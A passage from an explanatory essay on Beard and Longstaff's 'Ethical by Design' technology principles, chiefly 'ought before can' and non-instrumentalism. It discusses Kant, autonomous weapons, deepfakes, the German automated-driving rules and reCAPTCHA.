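# Matt Beard and Simon Longstaff's principles for technology design: "ought before can", non-instrumentalism and their use on AI systems

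## What the framework is and what it asks a designer to show

*Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology* (2018) is a framework for technology designers by the philosophers Matt Beard and Simon Longstaff. It was published by The Ethics Centre, a Sydney not-for-profit that advises companies, holds public events and runs a free ethics helpline. Longstaff became the Centre's first executive director in 1991. Beard works mostly on military ethics and has advised the Australian Army on military technology. The framework has eight principles, one of which, "ought before can", governs the other seven. In May 2026 the Centre released a new edition for AI by Aubrey Blanche, its director of ethical advisory and strategic partnerships.

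Beard and Longstaff wrote mainly for designers who see no ethical problem in their work. They observe that killer robots and nuclear power already attract plenty of moral argument, and that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew what kind of choice they faced. Beard and Longstaff think the risk is greater in design work where the stakes are not obvious and the harms are hard to foresee. They intend the principles to cover everything from algorithms and synthetic biology to wheelbarrows.

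Beard and Longstaff start from the premise that human beings have a value that deserves respect whatever the sacrifice, and they admit that not everyone shares this premise. To widen the framework's appeal, they draw on six schools of ethics, including consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and deontology, which puts duties first. They then look for principles that people of any school could accept. Their method is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting both particular judgements and general views until they fit together.

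### Three questions about any artefact

In this framework, an artefact is anything that people make and use to reach a goal. This definition leads to two ethical questions, whether the goal is just and whether the means are acceptable. Slave collars fail the first test because slavery is wrong, however well the collar works. Surveillance equipment raises the second question because it may serve public safety and still invade everyone's privacy. Beard and Longstaff add a question about unintended effects, using Facebook as an example. Facebook said it had not predicted that outsiders would use its platform to manipulate people for political ends, as happened in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Beard and Longstaff consider a design process that misses such a risk ethically inadequate, whatever its goals and means.

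Beard and Longstaff apply the questions to a 2014 study in which researchers used Facebook's algorithm to control whether people saw positive or negative posts, and found that the feed could influence their moods. The goal, to understand and produce the spread of emotion, looks doubtful to anyone who values self-determination. The means fell short of normal research practice because the researchers did not screen users for mental health problems, debrief them or offer them support. Under unintended effects, Beard and Longstaff list self-harm, suicide and the later use of the same technique for unjust goals. They give no evidence that any of these happened, so their criticism on this third question is that the researchers were careless about a risk.

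Beard and Longstaff use "techno-logic" to explain why capable people ran the study at all. This is their word for the habit of seeing everything as something to measure, control and use. They take the idea from Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, twentieth-century philosophers who saw technology as above all a way of thinking. Beard and Longstaff credit techno-logic with much of the rise in living standards since the scientific revolution. It becomes dangerous when people apply it to things that have more than a use value, especially other people. A team reviewing its own work can check for symptoms by asking whether its idea of excellence extends beyond efficiency and control, and whether many people built the technology but few knew what it was for.

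One more term belongs here. An affordance is a feature of an artefact that invites, allows, discourages or blocks a certain use. Jenny Davis and James Chouinard sorted affordances into six kinds in 2016, and the framework adopts their vocabulary. A cash machine "demands" a PIN, because nobody can reach an account without one. A doorbell only "requests" a ring, since the visitor can still knock. Small, hidden text "discourages" people from leaving a mailing list, and a password "refuses" entry to those who lack it. (The other two kinds are encouraging and allowing.)

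Affordances matter because users do not always do what designers intended. A homeless person may sleep on a bench designed for sitting, unless an armrest gets in the way. On this account, an object's purpose emerges in stages. The designer proposes functions and builds in features, the user assesses those features, and then the user decides what to do with the object. The designer's intention matters only to the extent that it is built into the features.

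### Why the authors reject neutrality

Technological instrumentalism is the view that technology is a neutral tool and only its users deserve blame, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do". Beard and Longstaff accept that a gun has no motives, but they object that its design changes the agency of whoever picks it up. That person now sees possible targets and faces a new choice between shooting and not shooting. Making a gun also commits the maker to the judgement that killing is sometimes acceptable, much as inventing the car meant treating freedom of movement as a good. Their second argument concerns techno-logic, a way of thinking in which people look for an invention whatever the problem and miss other kinds of remedy. The Gatling gun, for example, was meant to reduce casualties.

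A defender of neutrality could accept that technology influences people and still insist that only people can be blamed for harm. Beard and Longstaff agree about blame, and hold that an artefact can be causally responsible for harm but not morally responsible, at least until some machine acquires a conscience and the rest of what makes us human. One of the six kinds of affordance, allowing, is also neutral by definition: a car allows many speeds without favouring any. So the claim that technology is never value-neutral applies better to whole artefacts than to each feature. The rest of the framework depends only on the practical consequence of that claim, which is that designers share responsibility for harm with users because they choose the features that make some acts easy and others hard.

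Non-instrumentalism, the first of the seven principles, says that designers must never make people, or anything else that has value in itself regardless of its usefulness, mere parts of a machine. The name can be confusing because technological instrumentalism is a separate idea, the belief that technology is neutral. Someone who holds that belief could still follow the principle.

### The eight principles

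Beard and Longstaff number their principles from 00 to 07.

- 00, Ought before can: the fact that a team can build something does not mean it should, so ask why before asking whether it is possible.
- 01, Non-instrumentalism: never design technology in which people, or other things of intrinsic value, are merely a part of the machine.
- 02, Self-determination: maximise the freedom of everyone the design affects.
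- 03, Responsibility: anticipate all possible uses and design for them.
- 04, Net benefit: do as much good and as little harm as possible.
- 05, Fairness: treat like cases alike and different cases differently.
- 06, Accessibility: design so as to include the most vulnerable user.
- 07, Purpose: be honest and clear about what the design is for, and make it fit for that.

Some descriptions of the framework count seven principles because they leave out number 00, which governs the rest. The Ethics Centre does this in its summary of Beard's *How to build good technology* (2019), a talk at a conference of the software company Atlassian, and in the entry for the 2018 paper in *Thought Leadership*, its list of publications. Principles 01 to 07 each come with rules of thumb, questions for the design team, suggested solutions and a case study, while the governing principle has a single page of argument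 and a line from *Jurassic Park*.

### The burden of proof

*With great power comes great responsibility* (2018), an Ethics Centre article presenting Beard's case two months after the paper came out, argues that designers should explain how a product will do what they promise, and produce the evidence. Technology companies were already saying in 2018 that they accepted responsibility. The article quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling the US Congress that Facebook must make sure people use its tools for good, but an outsider can't check such a general statement.

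The 2018 paper turns this into a procedure by placing the burden of proof on the technologist, who has to show how the design gives effect to each principle. The means will be functions (what the artefact does) and features (the characteristics through which the artefact and user do it together). For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might point to a test comparing the rankings of older and younger candidates with similar records as evidence of fairness, and to a log of how recruiters use the scores as evidence of responsibility.

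Its account must then meet four standards. A reasonable, independent and informed person must be able to understand it. A third party must be able to assure it, which means checking the evidence and vouching for the account. The account must be accessible to anyone with an interest in the artefact's use and effects, including rejected applicants. It must also be complete, covering every relevant principle. Beard and Longstaff relax the access requirement in two cases. Designers may withhold details that would help people defeat a safeguard, and the makers of classified technology may answer to an authorised independent body instead of the public. A company may protect a proprietary algorithm, but must still allow it to be audited.

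Some principles will not apply to some artefacts, and some solutions will be unworkable. A designer who sets one aside must answer the question "if not, why not, and what else?" Suppose the company in the example cannot let applicants opt out of the ranking. It must explain why and, so that the explanation does not become a mere excuse, give evidence of another measure that protects their freedom, perhaps a review by a human recruiter on request.

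Beard and Longstaff apply the principles to every element of a technology, and they call the whole artefact ethically unsatisfactory if a single feature fails. If this standard is read literally, nearly every technology would fail it, because several principles require designers to maximise something, and no product maximises both freedom and benefit. Beard and Longstaff probably intend something milder, since elsewhere they ask designers to reduce harm as far as is "reasonably possible". But they set no threshold, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a feature passes.

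### A mark that never reached the market

Beard and Longstaff proposed a system in three stages: designers would supply evidence that a new technology meets the ethical requirements, an independent third party would check and assure it, and the technology would go to market with a mark. They left open whether the law should require developers to take part and which principles should be obligatory.

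The Centre appears never to have built the scheme. The paper ends with a list of further projects, from hackathons to research on measuring harm, but the scheme is not among them. It is also missing from the publications list in *Thought Leadership*, which now features the AI edition. The Ethics Centre's media release for that edition, *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), instead describes the principles as the basis of the Centre's advice to organisations that want to adopt AI. Advising an organisation is a different job from vouching for its product to strangers, which an adviser is badly placed to do.

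Others have shown that such marks are feasible. In November 2018, the Australian Market and Social Research Society launched a Fair Data mark for organisations that commit to ten principles and pass an independent audit, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Ethical Trust Mark Promotes Fair Data Use For Australian Businesses* (2018). For AI, the engineers' association IEEE has a set of ethical criteria and assessment methods called IEEE CertifAIEd. According to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*, the testing company TÜV SÜD offers certification under it, but turning ethical criteria into assessment criteria is difficult.

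A certification mark would not have settled everything either. When researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, interviewed and surveyed people about certification, respondents found outside assessment useful, but less so than they had hoped. The institute's *Certifying trustworthiness* reports that they saw a mark as an indicator, not a guarantee, and thought it supported only a baseline of trust.

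### Principles without enforcement

Without a checker, the framework is open to the general criticism of AI ethics that lists of principles change little. The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes argues that AI ethics cannot be based on commonly held principles, because they are too vague to apply, people do not in fact agree on them, and organisations that endorse them drop them when they become inconvenient in a particular case. Beard and Longstaff can partly answer the charge of vagueness, because a designer who must explain in public how a feature serves fairness has to commit to an interpretation of the word. On agreement, they appeal to six schools of ethics, which will persuade those who share the premise about human value. They have a much weaker answer to the third reason, because a company that polices itself can always find a reply to "if not, why not, and what else?"

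Recent Australian experience gives the complaint some support. The federal government had its own voluntary AI principles, but the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* now describes them in the past tense, as having "guided" businesses. The Menzies Foundation's *Australia's Moral Compass in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats writing principles as only the first of three tasks. The second is to put them into practice through audits, standards and accountability mechanisms. The foundation also cautions that government backing may not last, since a new administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in early 2025.

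Beard and Longstaff decline to write detailed rules because they think rules would encourage designers to comply instead of taking responsibility for their decisions, and because no single set could fit both a household appliance and a living organism. They leave it to biologists, for example, to work out what an off-switch would look like in synthetic biology. They also concede that the framework "isn't a silver bullet", and point out that clear guidelines in medicine have not ended malpractice.

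Beard and Longstaff's remedy is professional education, which they illustrate with a story from the Vietnam War. An officer finds a young marine pointing his rifle at a Vietnamese woman's head. The officer says "Marines don't do that" rather than reciting military law, and the marine lowers the weapon. Beard and Longstaff argue that designers need the same sense of belonging to a profession with commitments, strong enough to hold when no regulator is watching.

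The story of the marine is a good one, but it supports less than Beard and Longstaff want it to. The marine had an officer beside him, backed by a system of military justice. Medicine, too, has boards that can end a doctor's career, while most software designers have no comparable oversight. Education may well make people care about the principles, but the story gives no reason to think education could replace the independent check that Beard and Longstaff themselves proposed.

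### The 2026 edition for AI

Blanche joined the Centre in late 2025, as The Ethics Centre's *Meet Aubrey Blanche* (2025) announced, after more than thirteen years advising multinational technology companies on organisational responsibility. "Ethical by Design: Good Technology Principles for AI" followed on 11 May 2026. Beard and Longstaff wrote mainly for designers in 2018. Blanche's edition is for a wider readership of organisations, policymakers and practitioners who design, deploy or govern AI, according to The Ethics Centre's introductory page, *Ethical by Design* (2026).

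The Centre describes the core principles as unchanged and counts eight of them. Since "ought before can" remains the central question, the eighth is most likely the old number 00, now included in the total. According to The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), the application of the principles has changed. The 2018 principles were written when AI was largely a specialist concern, and systems that learn can produce results that their designers neither intended nor can fully explain, which makes it harder to say who is accountable. The edition gives particular attention to the environmental impact of training and running models, the hidden labour of the people who label data and moderate content, and the risks of synthetic media such as deepfakes. It pairs each principle with practical actions, which partly answers the criticism that the principles are vague.

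The same explainer also restates the test for whether an AI system should exist. As in 2018, the system's purpose must be legitimate and its means ethical. But the Centre has replaced Beard and Longstaff's third question, about unintended effects, with the question of whether the costs are fairly distributed.

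## Deciding whether to build at all: ought before can

A design team can make something fair, accessible and honestly labelled that nobody should have made. The governing principle, "ought before can", covers such cases. Beard and Longstaff make three claims under this principle that differ widely in strength.

Beard and Longstaff's principle of "ought before can" combines three claims. The mildest, which few people would deny, is that being able to build something does not justify building it. The second is that "why?" comes before "can we?". Beard and Longstaff quote the design theorist Richard Buchanan, who calls design "an art of forethought", and they treat ethical reflection as a precondition of the work. The third and most demanding claim is that ethical principles override every other opportunity and concern, and that no technology is useful or original enough to excuse a team from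 them.

The order matters because a team often has to build part of a thing to find out whether it can build it. By then there is a prototype, a budget and people whose jobs depend on going ahead. With software, the team may already have built the whole thing, since a working demonstration of a face-swapping program can already swap faces. Beard and Longstaff count a thing's non-existence among the strongest protections against ethical mistakes, and a team loses that protection once it has built the thing.

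Putting "ought before can" means that profit, prestige, novelty and the fear of a rival's head start must give way to ethics. Usefulness to people is already an ethical matter in this framework, because net benefit is one of the principles. The Ethics Centre took the same position on AI in 2026, when it accepted that commercial and competitive pressures are real but denied that they change the ethics. But "ought before can" gives no guidance when two ethical principles conflict, and the hardest decisions about whether to build involve such conflicts.

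### "Ought implies can" and its reversal

Beard and Longstaff model their principle on a maxim that philosophers have long accepted, "ought implies can". It means that if a person has a duty to do something, then that person can do it, so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The maxim does not imply that people ought to do whatever they can. Inferring a duty from an ability reverses the conditional, like concluding that an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal. Impossibility also removes only the duty to do something, and does not make it wrong to try.

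Longstaff, who traces the maxim to Immanuel Kant, explained it in a May 2026 interview with the podcast network Day One. The published transcript swaps the names of guest and host. He said nobody could call his host a bad person for failing to levitate. He then applied the maxim to OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing over its change from a charity to a profit-making company. Longstaff guessed that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had found that no charity could raise the billions the project needed. In that case, Longstaff said, Altman had no duty to continue it as a charity, but he still owed the donors an honest account and a choice between consenting to the change and taking their money back. Longstaff added that he did not know whether Altman had offered this.

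The two maxims are compatible if we distinguish permission from duty, though they may seem to disagree about whether a team should first ask what it ought to build or what it can build. If a duty requires an ability, only the question of duty has to wait until the team knows what is possible. A team can consider whether a malaria vaccine would be worth having, and whether a laboratory may make it by a given method, before the chemistry works. Whether the laboratory has a duty to produce the vaccine depends on the chemistry. So a team can ask whether the thing would be good and acceptable, then whether it is possible, and only then whether anyone is obliged to make it.

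Hasan Ozbekhan, a systems planner, criticised the inference from "can" to "ought" half a century before the framework appeared, in *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), subtitled "'can' implies 'ought'". Anderson (1968) included the paper in *Planning for Diversity and Choice*, the record of a conference held in Massachusetts in October 1966. Ozbekhan described a civilisation that regarded technology as triumphant. His remedy was to establish norms first and then assess feasibility in their light, which he expected to free policy from mere expediency. This is close to Beard and Longstaff's order, but Ozbekhan was writing about public policy, which can bind everyone, whereas a design team decides only for itself.

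Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA, made an early version of the argument about AI. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. Unlike Beard and Longstaff's principle, his argument depends on a prediction about what machines cannot become.

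Longstaff told Day One that many people in the technology industry still treat being able to do something as permission to do it, and he objected that he could also rob a bank.

### From principle to procedure

Beard and Longstaff give no procedure on the page about the governing principle. Their later questions and rules about purpose supply most of one.

A team starts by naming the problem it wants to solve. For the company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the problem might be that recruiters cannot carefully read two thousand applications for one post. A team should stop if it can say only that it has a language model and that recruitment is a large market, because neither is a problem to solve.

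The next test is the technology's purpose. Beard and Longstaff reject technology that aims at evil, as well as technology that aims at neutrality and offers nothing to the common good. Toys and games can still pass, because the list of benefits includes human wellbeing and inspiring wonder. The rule excludes products made only because they were possible or would sell. For the ranking company, giving every applicant a proper reading is a legitimate purpose, but weeding out people who might join a union is not, even though much the same code could do both.

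The next step is to ask what would happen if the product did not exist, and who would suffer most. Without the ranking software, recruiters would lose time and some applications would be read by tired recruiters. These harms are real but not grave, so the company would have little to justify a serious risk. A hospital would have a much stronger case for a system that detects sepsis early, because patients might die without it. The team then decides whether to build the product, and it must be free to decide against it.

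Beard and Longstaff say that if a team cannot make a technology reasonably effective or efficient without violating another principle, the team should not build it, except as a test model for improving effectiveness or efficiency. Suppose the ranking program is accurate only when it reads applicants' private messages. The company might build a trial version while it looks for a better method, but it could not sell that version. The exception applies only to the rules on effectiveness and efficiency, so it does not permit a test model of a technology with a bad purpose, such as a slave collar.

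Beard (2019), in *To fix the problem of deepfakes we must treat the cause*, asked whether software that places one person's face on another's body in a video should exist at all. A Reddit user had put film stars' faces into pornography, and platforms including Twitter and Pornhub had moved quickly to remove such videos. Beard expected people to find a way round every method of detection. He thought it "pretty clear" that nobody should have developed the software, and he wanted people to ask why anyone had thought it a good idea. He had the same doubt about DeepNude, an app that simulated a naked picture of a woman from a clothed one. Beard called it "the conscience of hindsight" when the app's creator withdrew it because misuse was too likely.

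DeepNude is easier to judge because its only function is abuse. Its purpose is enough to condemn it, without any estimate of how many people will misuse it. Face-swapping in general is harder to condemn. Beard describes a video in which the film-maker Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to say things he hadn't said, to show the public what the technique could do. "Why build it?" has a clear answer for a finished product with a single function, but the inventor of a general technique may not be able to list its purposes. The verdict then depends on weighing harms, and people can dispute how to weigh them.

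A team attached to its own project may also be the wrong group to decide whether to build it. In another 2019 article, Beard recommended a red team, a group that tries to prove a product is unethical and asks, among other things, whether the developers should have taken on the project at all. He would bring in the red team once the product exists, which is late for applying "ought before can". His other suggestion, an ethical "pre-mortem", fits the principle better. The developers imagine that the product has become a moral failure, work back to the causes, and ask whether they can reduce the risk enough to justify going ahead.

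### Autonomous weapons

Beard and Longstaff name the governing principle as a possible solution in only one case study, on "killer robots". They fairly present the case for these weapons, which is that robots might reduce deaths and trauma by keeping soldiers off the battlefield, and might kill fewer civilians if they make better decisions than people do. A state fighting a just war could therefore have an acceptable purpose for the weapons, and could point to soldiers and civilians who might suffer without them.

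The objections concern the means and the effects. War has more variables than a designer can account for, and malicious people could obtain the weapons. Beard and Longstaff also describe an "accountability gap", since it may be unclear who must answer for it when a robot kills the wrong person.

One remedy is a human arbiter who approves each lethal act, as the pilot of an armed drone does. A stronger one is not to build the weapons. Beard and Longstaff report that "some have argued" for this, but they do not adopt the position themselves.

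An arbiter makes someone formally accountable, but a person with a few seconds to approve a target that a machine has picked may take the blame without having exercised much judgement. A later owner can also remove the arbiter, so the remedy does little to prevent malevolent use. Not building the weapons avoids both problems, but any lives they would have saved are lost. Beard and Longstaff also cite Albert Camus, who held that killing cannot be justified unless the killer is willing to die. Drone pilots usually sit far from danger, so if Camus's condition counts against killer robots, it seems to count against the drones on which the remedy is modelled.

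Governments have taken up the idea of an arbiter for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, but this did not cover other weapons. Wider talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a few military powers can hold up a ban.

A company can set its own limits on how its technology is used. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, including for autonomous warfare. Longstaff defended the refusal on Day One. He said that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, could find and exploit weaknesses in any system, and that a lawful use of such a weapon might still be irresponsible. He accepted that suppliers of weaker tools might reasonably decide otherwise. However, Anthropic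 was refusing a use of its technology and had still chosen to build the model.

### "Someone else will build it"

People often respond to proposals for restraint by saying that the technology will arrive anyway. Beard and Longstaff treat this as technological determinism and distinguish a grand version from a practical one. In the grand version, nothing can hold back human invention. They answer that every step depends on somebody's choice. If gene editing to relieve suffering leads to a genetically superior class, people will have chosen each stage.

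They add that belief in determinism may weaken restraint, citing experiments by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler in which people cheated more after reading arguments against free will. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues largely failed to replicate the result in five studies published in 2020, but the point about choice does not depend on that result.

A more tempting, practical version of the argument is that if somebody is going to build the technology and profit from it, it may as well be me. Beard and Longstaff reply that their loved ones will certainly die one day, but this would not justify killing them for pay. The analogy shows that an outcome's being inevitable does not excuse whoever brings it about. It works less well against a builder with better motives. Killing is wrong in itself, but building a technology is often wrong only because of its consequences, which may be much the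 same whoever builds it. A careful company can also argue that a careless one would take its place. Murder also brings death years early, so it is fair to ask how long a builder's restraint would delay the technology.

If several rivals are close behind, one company's restraint may do very little to hold back a technology. This does not refute the principle, which concerns what a builder may do rather than how much one builder can change an industry. An engineer who declines to work on an unsafe dam is not wrong to decline just because another engineer takes the job. But slowing a whole technology would take rules that bind competitors too, so the case for a single company's restraint as a way to do that is weak.

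### The cost of waiting

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in the *Boston Globe* that bioethicists should "get out of the way" of research. As Beard and Longstaff present the argument, it is unethical to delay life-saving technology until people have settled every ethical issue. They agree that delay does moral harm, but reply that adding ethics afterwards does harm too, because by then the technology exists. They call this a "double-bind", in which designers either let bad technology into the world or keep good technology from developing fast enough. They want people to work out how to balance these two risks before the moment of decision, but they give no rule for doing so.

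Pinker's argument applies more strongly to some parts of the process than to others. A team with a promising cancer drug can say at once what the drug is for and who would suffer without it, so asking "why build it?" takes almost no time in the cases he cares about most. The team spends its time gathering evidence that the drug is safe.

Longstaff's own proposal for AI faces this difficulty. He suggested on Day One that society could leave routine automation alone and treat the most dangerous systems like new medicines, releasing them only once their purpose is clear and they have proved effective and safe. He argued that this would not limit innovation, since developers would remain free to choose their own values and methods. That is too hopeful, because drug trials take years and some patients die before a good drug reaches them. Approval may well be worth the delay, because it also keeps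 harmful drugs away from patients, but Longstaff should take the delay into account. His proposal also checks systems at release, long after developers have decided to build them.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is awkward for "ought before can", which puts the main ethical question at the point where a team knows least about the technology's effects.

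Asking why a technology should be built may not reveal its dangers, as one of Beard and Longstaff's own cases shows. In 2001 Australian researchers tried to make a contraceptive vaccine to control mice, using the mousepox virus to carry it. Pest control is a legitimate purpose, so the question would have raised no alarm. The researchers added a gene to boost antibody production, but the altered virus also shut down the mice's defences. It killed all of them within nine days and proved unusually resistant to vaccination. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the same method might make a human disease far worse.

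Beard and Longstaff discuss remedies that limit the damage from an accident even if nobody predicted it. Researchers could restrict such experiments to viruses that cannot replicate, and they could release nothing until they were confident that an antidote was at least possible. These measures also suggest that a team should reconsider whether to continue, both after the first contained test and before any release.

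Builders can't plead ignorance if they made no effort to find out what their technology could do. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that we have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the power of our actions. Longstaff goes further for AI systems whose workings nobody can fully trace. He argues that if a company deploys one, society should hold the head of the company responsible as if that person had known what it would do. He calls this a "necessary fiction" and compares it with the rule that a government minister answers for a whole department. The fiction gives executives a strong reason to ask whether they should deploy a system at all. It helps less with something like the mousepox virus, where the harm could be far larger than anyone could answer for afterwards.

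## Checking that no one is used merely as a part: non-instrumentalism

The principle of non-instrumentalism addresses projects that have a good purpose but misuse someone in pursuing it. Beard and Longstaff take the principle from Immanuel Kant, and how much it forbids depends on his word "merely".

### Price, dignity and two versions of the principle

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), holds that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if an equivalent could replace it, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant gives this status to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he intends to break. The lender doesn't know what the borrower intends,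 so he cannot agree to it.

This rule lets people use each other in many ways. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of customers using waiters to get food and waiters using customers to get tips. Kant says that skill and diligence in work have a market price, so an employer can pay for an hour of somebody's work without putting a price on the person.

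Beard and Longstaff state their principle in a weaker and a stricter form. The weaker, headline version forbids technology in which people are "merely a part of the machine". The stricter version, a rule of thumb called "People aren't parts", holds that people belong in a technology's purpose, not in the technology itself. A courier who delivers whatever an app assigns is a part of the system, but not merely a part if she chose the job, knows the terms and can leave. The design still fails the stricter version because she performs one of its functions. A hospital alarm that summons a nurse would also fail, as would a killer robot with the human arbiter that Beard and Longstaff suggest.

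The stricter version may come from a slip. In a footnote on Kant, Beard and Longstaff write that we cannot use something with dignity as a means to our ends, which leaves out Kant's "merely". They also ask design teams whether a design treats people, animals or the environment as part of the technology and, if so, what measures protect them. This fits the milder version better, because asking about protective measures would be pointless if being a part were always wrong.

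### What "merely" means

Philosophers disagree about when using a person becomes merely using them. On one account, it happens when the person being used cannot share the other's goal. The lender, for example, cannot share the borrower's goal of never repaying him. But two tennis players who each want to be the sole champion cannot share each other's goal either, and neither wrongs the other by playing fairly.

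Onora O'Neill's test is possible consent, which means that people must be able to stop the use by refusing. A deceived person does not know what there is to refuse, and a mugger takes the wallet even if the victim refuses. This explains well what is wrong with hidden uses of people in technology. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it also seems to condemn a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger. Derek Parfit considered a different test, whether the person would have sufficient reason to agree. This permits too much, because a healthy patient arguably has sufficient reason to give up his organs, and his life, to save five others. It would be a particularly bad test for companies, which can nearly always think of a reason why their users ought to agree.

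Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, argues that whoever uses another person must have that person's actual consent and must, as a matter of principle, make the use depend on it. She cites Kant's remark that a servant "must also will it". Consent does not count if it rests on deceit or misunderstanding. It is also not enough that the person happens to agree. In her example, a dictator experiments on prisoners, one of whom is glad to take part for the good of humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because she would have gone ahead without his consent. The jogger case is not a problem for Kleingeld's account, since a rescuer who acts for the jogger's sake is not using her.

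Emergency medicine is a harder case for Kleingeld's account. Suppose a doctor judges that only an experimental treatment could save an unconscious patient, and enrols him in a study of it. The doctor uses him without his consent but seems to do nothing wrong. Consent can also be insufficient. A rich man might offer to educate a poor woman's children if she becomes his slave, and she might accept, knowing the terms fully. Kleingeld replies that nobody may ask for consent to degrading treatment.

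The headline version of non-instrumentalism, as Kleingeld would read it, is the more defensible one. People may be part of a technology if its operators would stop using them when they refused, and if the terms of their involvement do not exploit or degrade them. Emergencies need an exception. A reviewer can check much of this by finding out what happens to people who refuse.

### Rivers, animals and political communities

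Beard and Longstaff extend intrinsic value beyond people to ecosystems, some animals, political communities, great works of art and natural wonders. Kant, by contrast, classed beings without reason as things with only relative worth. Their example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which Beard and Longstaff describe as having the same rights as a human being. (New Zealand law in fact makes it a legal person, a status that companies also have.) They say that building a dam that used such a river merely as an instrument could be called unethical.

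A river cannot consent, so the test for people does not work for it. Guardians can speak for it, as they do for the Whanganui, but somebody still has to decide what counts as respecting a river that people also fish and travel on. Beard and Longstaff offer no test for this. A designer could at least be expected to show that the river or the animals would survive the use in good condition, and that the project did not treat their loss as just one more thing to weigh against the benefits.

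### Rules of thumb and design solutions

"People aren't parts" is one of five rules of thumb. Another is that designers should not reduce people to things, and must not make any trade-off that harms something of intrinsic value for the sake of something merely useful. Under the rule on "sacrificial tech", a machine that must choose between itself and something of intrinsic value should sacrifice itself, so a delivery robot should hit a wall rather than a pedestrian. The other two rules are that designers must not manipulate people and that they should promote dignity.

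Beard and Longstaff add three design solutions. "Explicit, enthusiastic consent" requires the designer to give users all the relevant information before they agree, and to ask for their consent again at regular intervals. "Protected by design" means building the protection into the product. For instance, an augmented-reality game could switch itself off around a fragile landmark. A "value hierarchy" ranks classes of goods and rules out trading a higher good for a lower one.

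Suppose that a warehouse can run its robots faster. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The faster setting saves $2 million a year and causes one serious injury. A weighted sum puts a money value on the injury, say $500,000, and subtracts it:

$2,000,000 − $500,000 = $1,500,000

The result is positive, so the software picks the faster setting. If the designers value an injury at $3 million, it keeps the slower setting, but it would switch if the same injury came with a saving of $4 million. A large enough saving will outweigh any finite value they choose. With ranked classes, the software compares injuries first and compares savings only if the injuries are equal. It would keep the slower setting however much the faster one saved, which is close to what Kant meant by a worth that has no equivalent.

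Strict ranking runs into trouble with small risks. Suppose an update would save $10 million and add a one-in-a-billion chance of one injury. In the weighted sum, with an injury valued at $500,000, that risk counts as a twentieth of a cent. Under strict ranking, the update is unacceptable because one in a billion is more than zero. Nearly every change to a warehouse slightly affects somebody's risk, so exact ties would almost never occur and money would almost never affect the decision.

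Designers therefore need a threshold below which they disregard a risk, and Beard and Longstaff do not supply one. The threshold should apply to the whole fleet, or a company could get any total risk approved by spreading it across enough robots. If each robot is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody in a year, a fleet of 500,000 has about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one injury. Whoever sets the threshold will also have to consider what extra safety costs, so money still enters the decision, but at least it does so only once and openly.

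### The German rules on automated driving

Beard and Longstaff point to a variant of their principle in the work of a German government panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the panel, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its twenty rules are non-binding recommendations, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017).

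The commission uses ranked classes when a crash is unavoidable. Within the limits of the technology, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Beard and Longstaff would need at least one more class, because they think some animals have intrinsic value.

A hierarchy doesn't help when both possible victims are people. The commission forbids choosing between them by age, gender or physical or mental condition. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge based this on the inviolability of human dignity. The commission also forbids offsetting one victim against another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two positions are consistent if the program lowers everybody's risk in advance without picking out a particular person to sacrifice.

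The commission explains when small risks are acceptable, which the value hierarchy does not. It says that protecting individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations, but that some unavoidable risk is acceptable if automated driving does less harm overall than human driving. This test works because it can compare automated driving with a dangerous human practice. The maker of a wholly new kind of product has no such baseline and would have to defend a risk threshold directly.

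The commission's ban on degrading a person to a "mere network element" is the closest match to "merely a part of the machine". The commission applies the ban to laws that would force everyone to use fully automated transport and to conditions that would leave people no practical alternative, so people may still join the network by choice.

### reCAPTCHA

Beard and Longstaff use reCAPTCHA as a case study. Websites use this test to tell people from software. It appeared in 2007, and Google bought it in 2009. Visitors typed out distorted words or picked the images that contained an object such as a lion. Most did not know that their answers were training AI to read text and recognise pictures.

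Visitors had to prove they were human anyway, but the early version made them do extra work for the training. It showed two words. The software already knew one and used it as the test. A scanner had failed to read the other, and typing it was unpaid work. The box carried the slogan "stop spam, read books", so the purpose was not a secret, but few people would have understood the arrangement from four words. Anyone who understood it and objected could only give up on the website.

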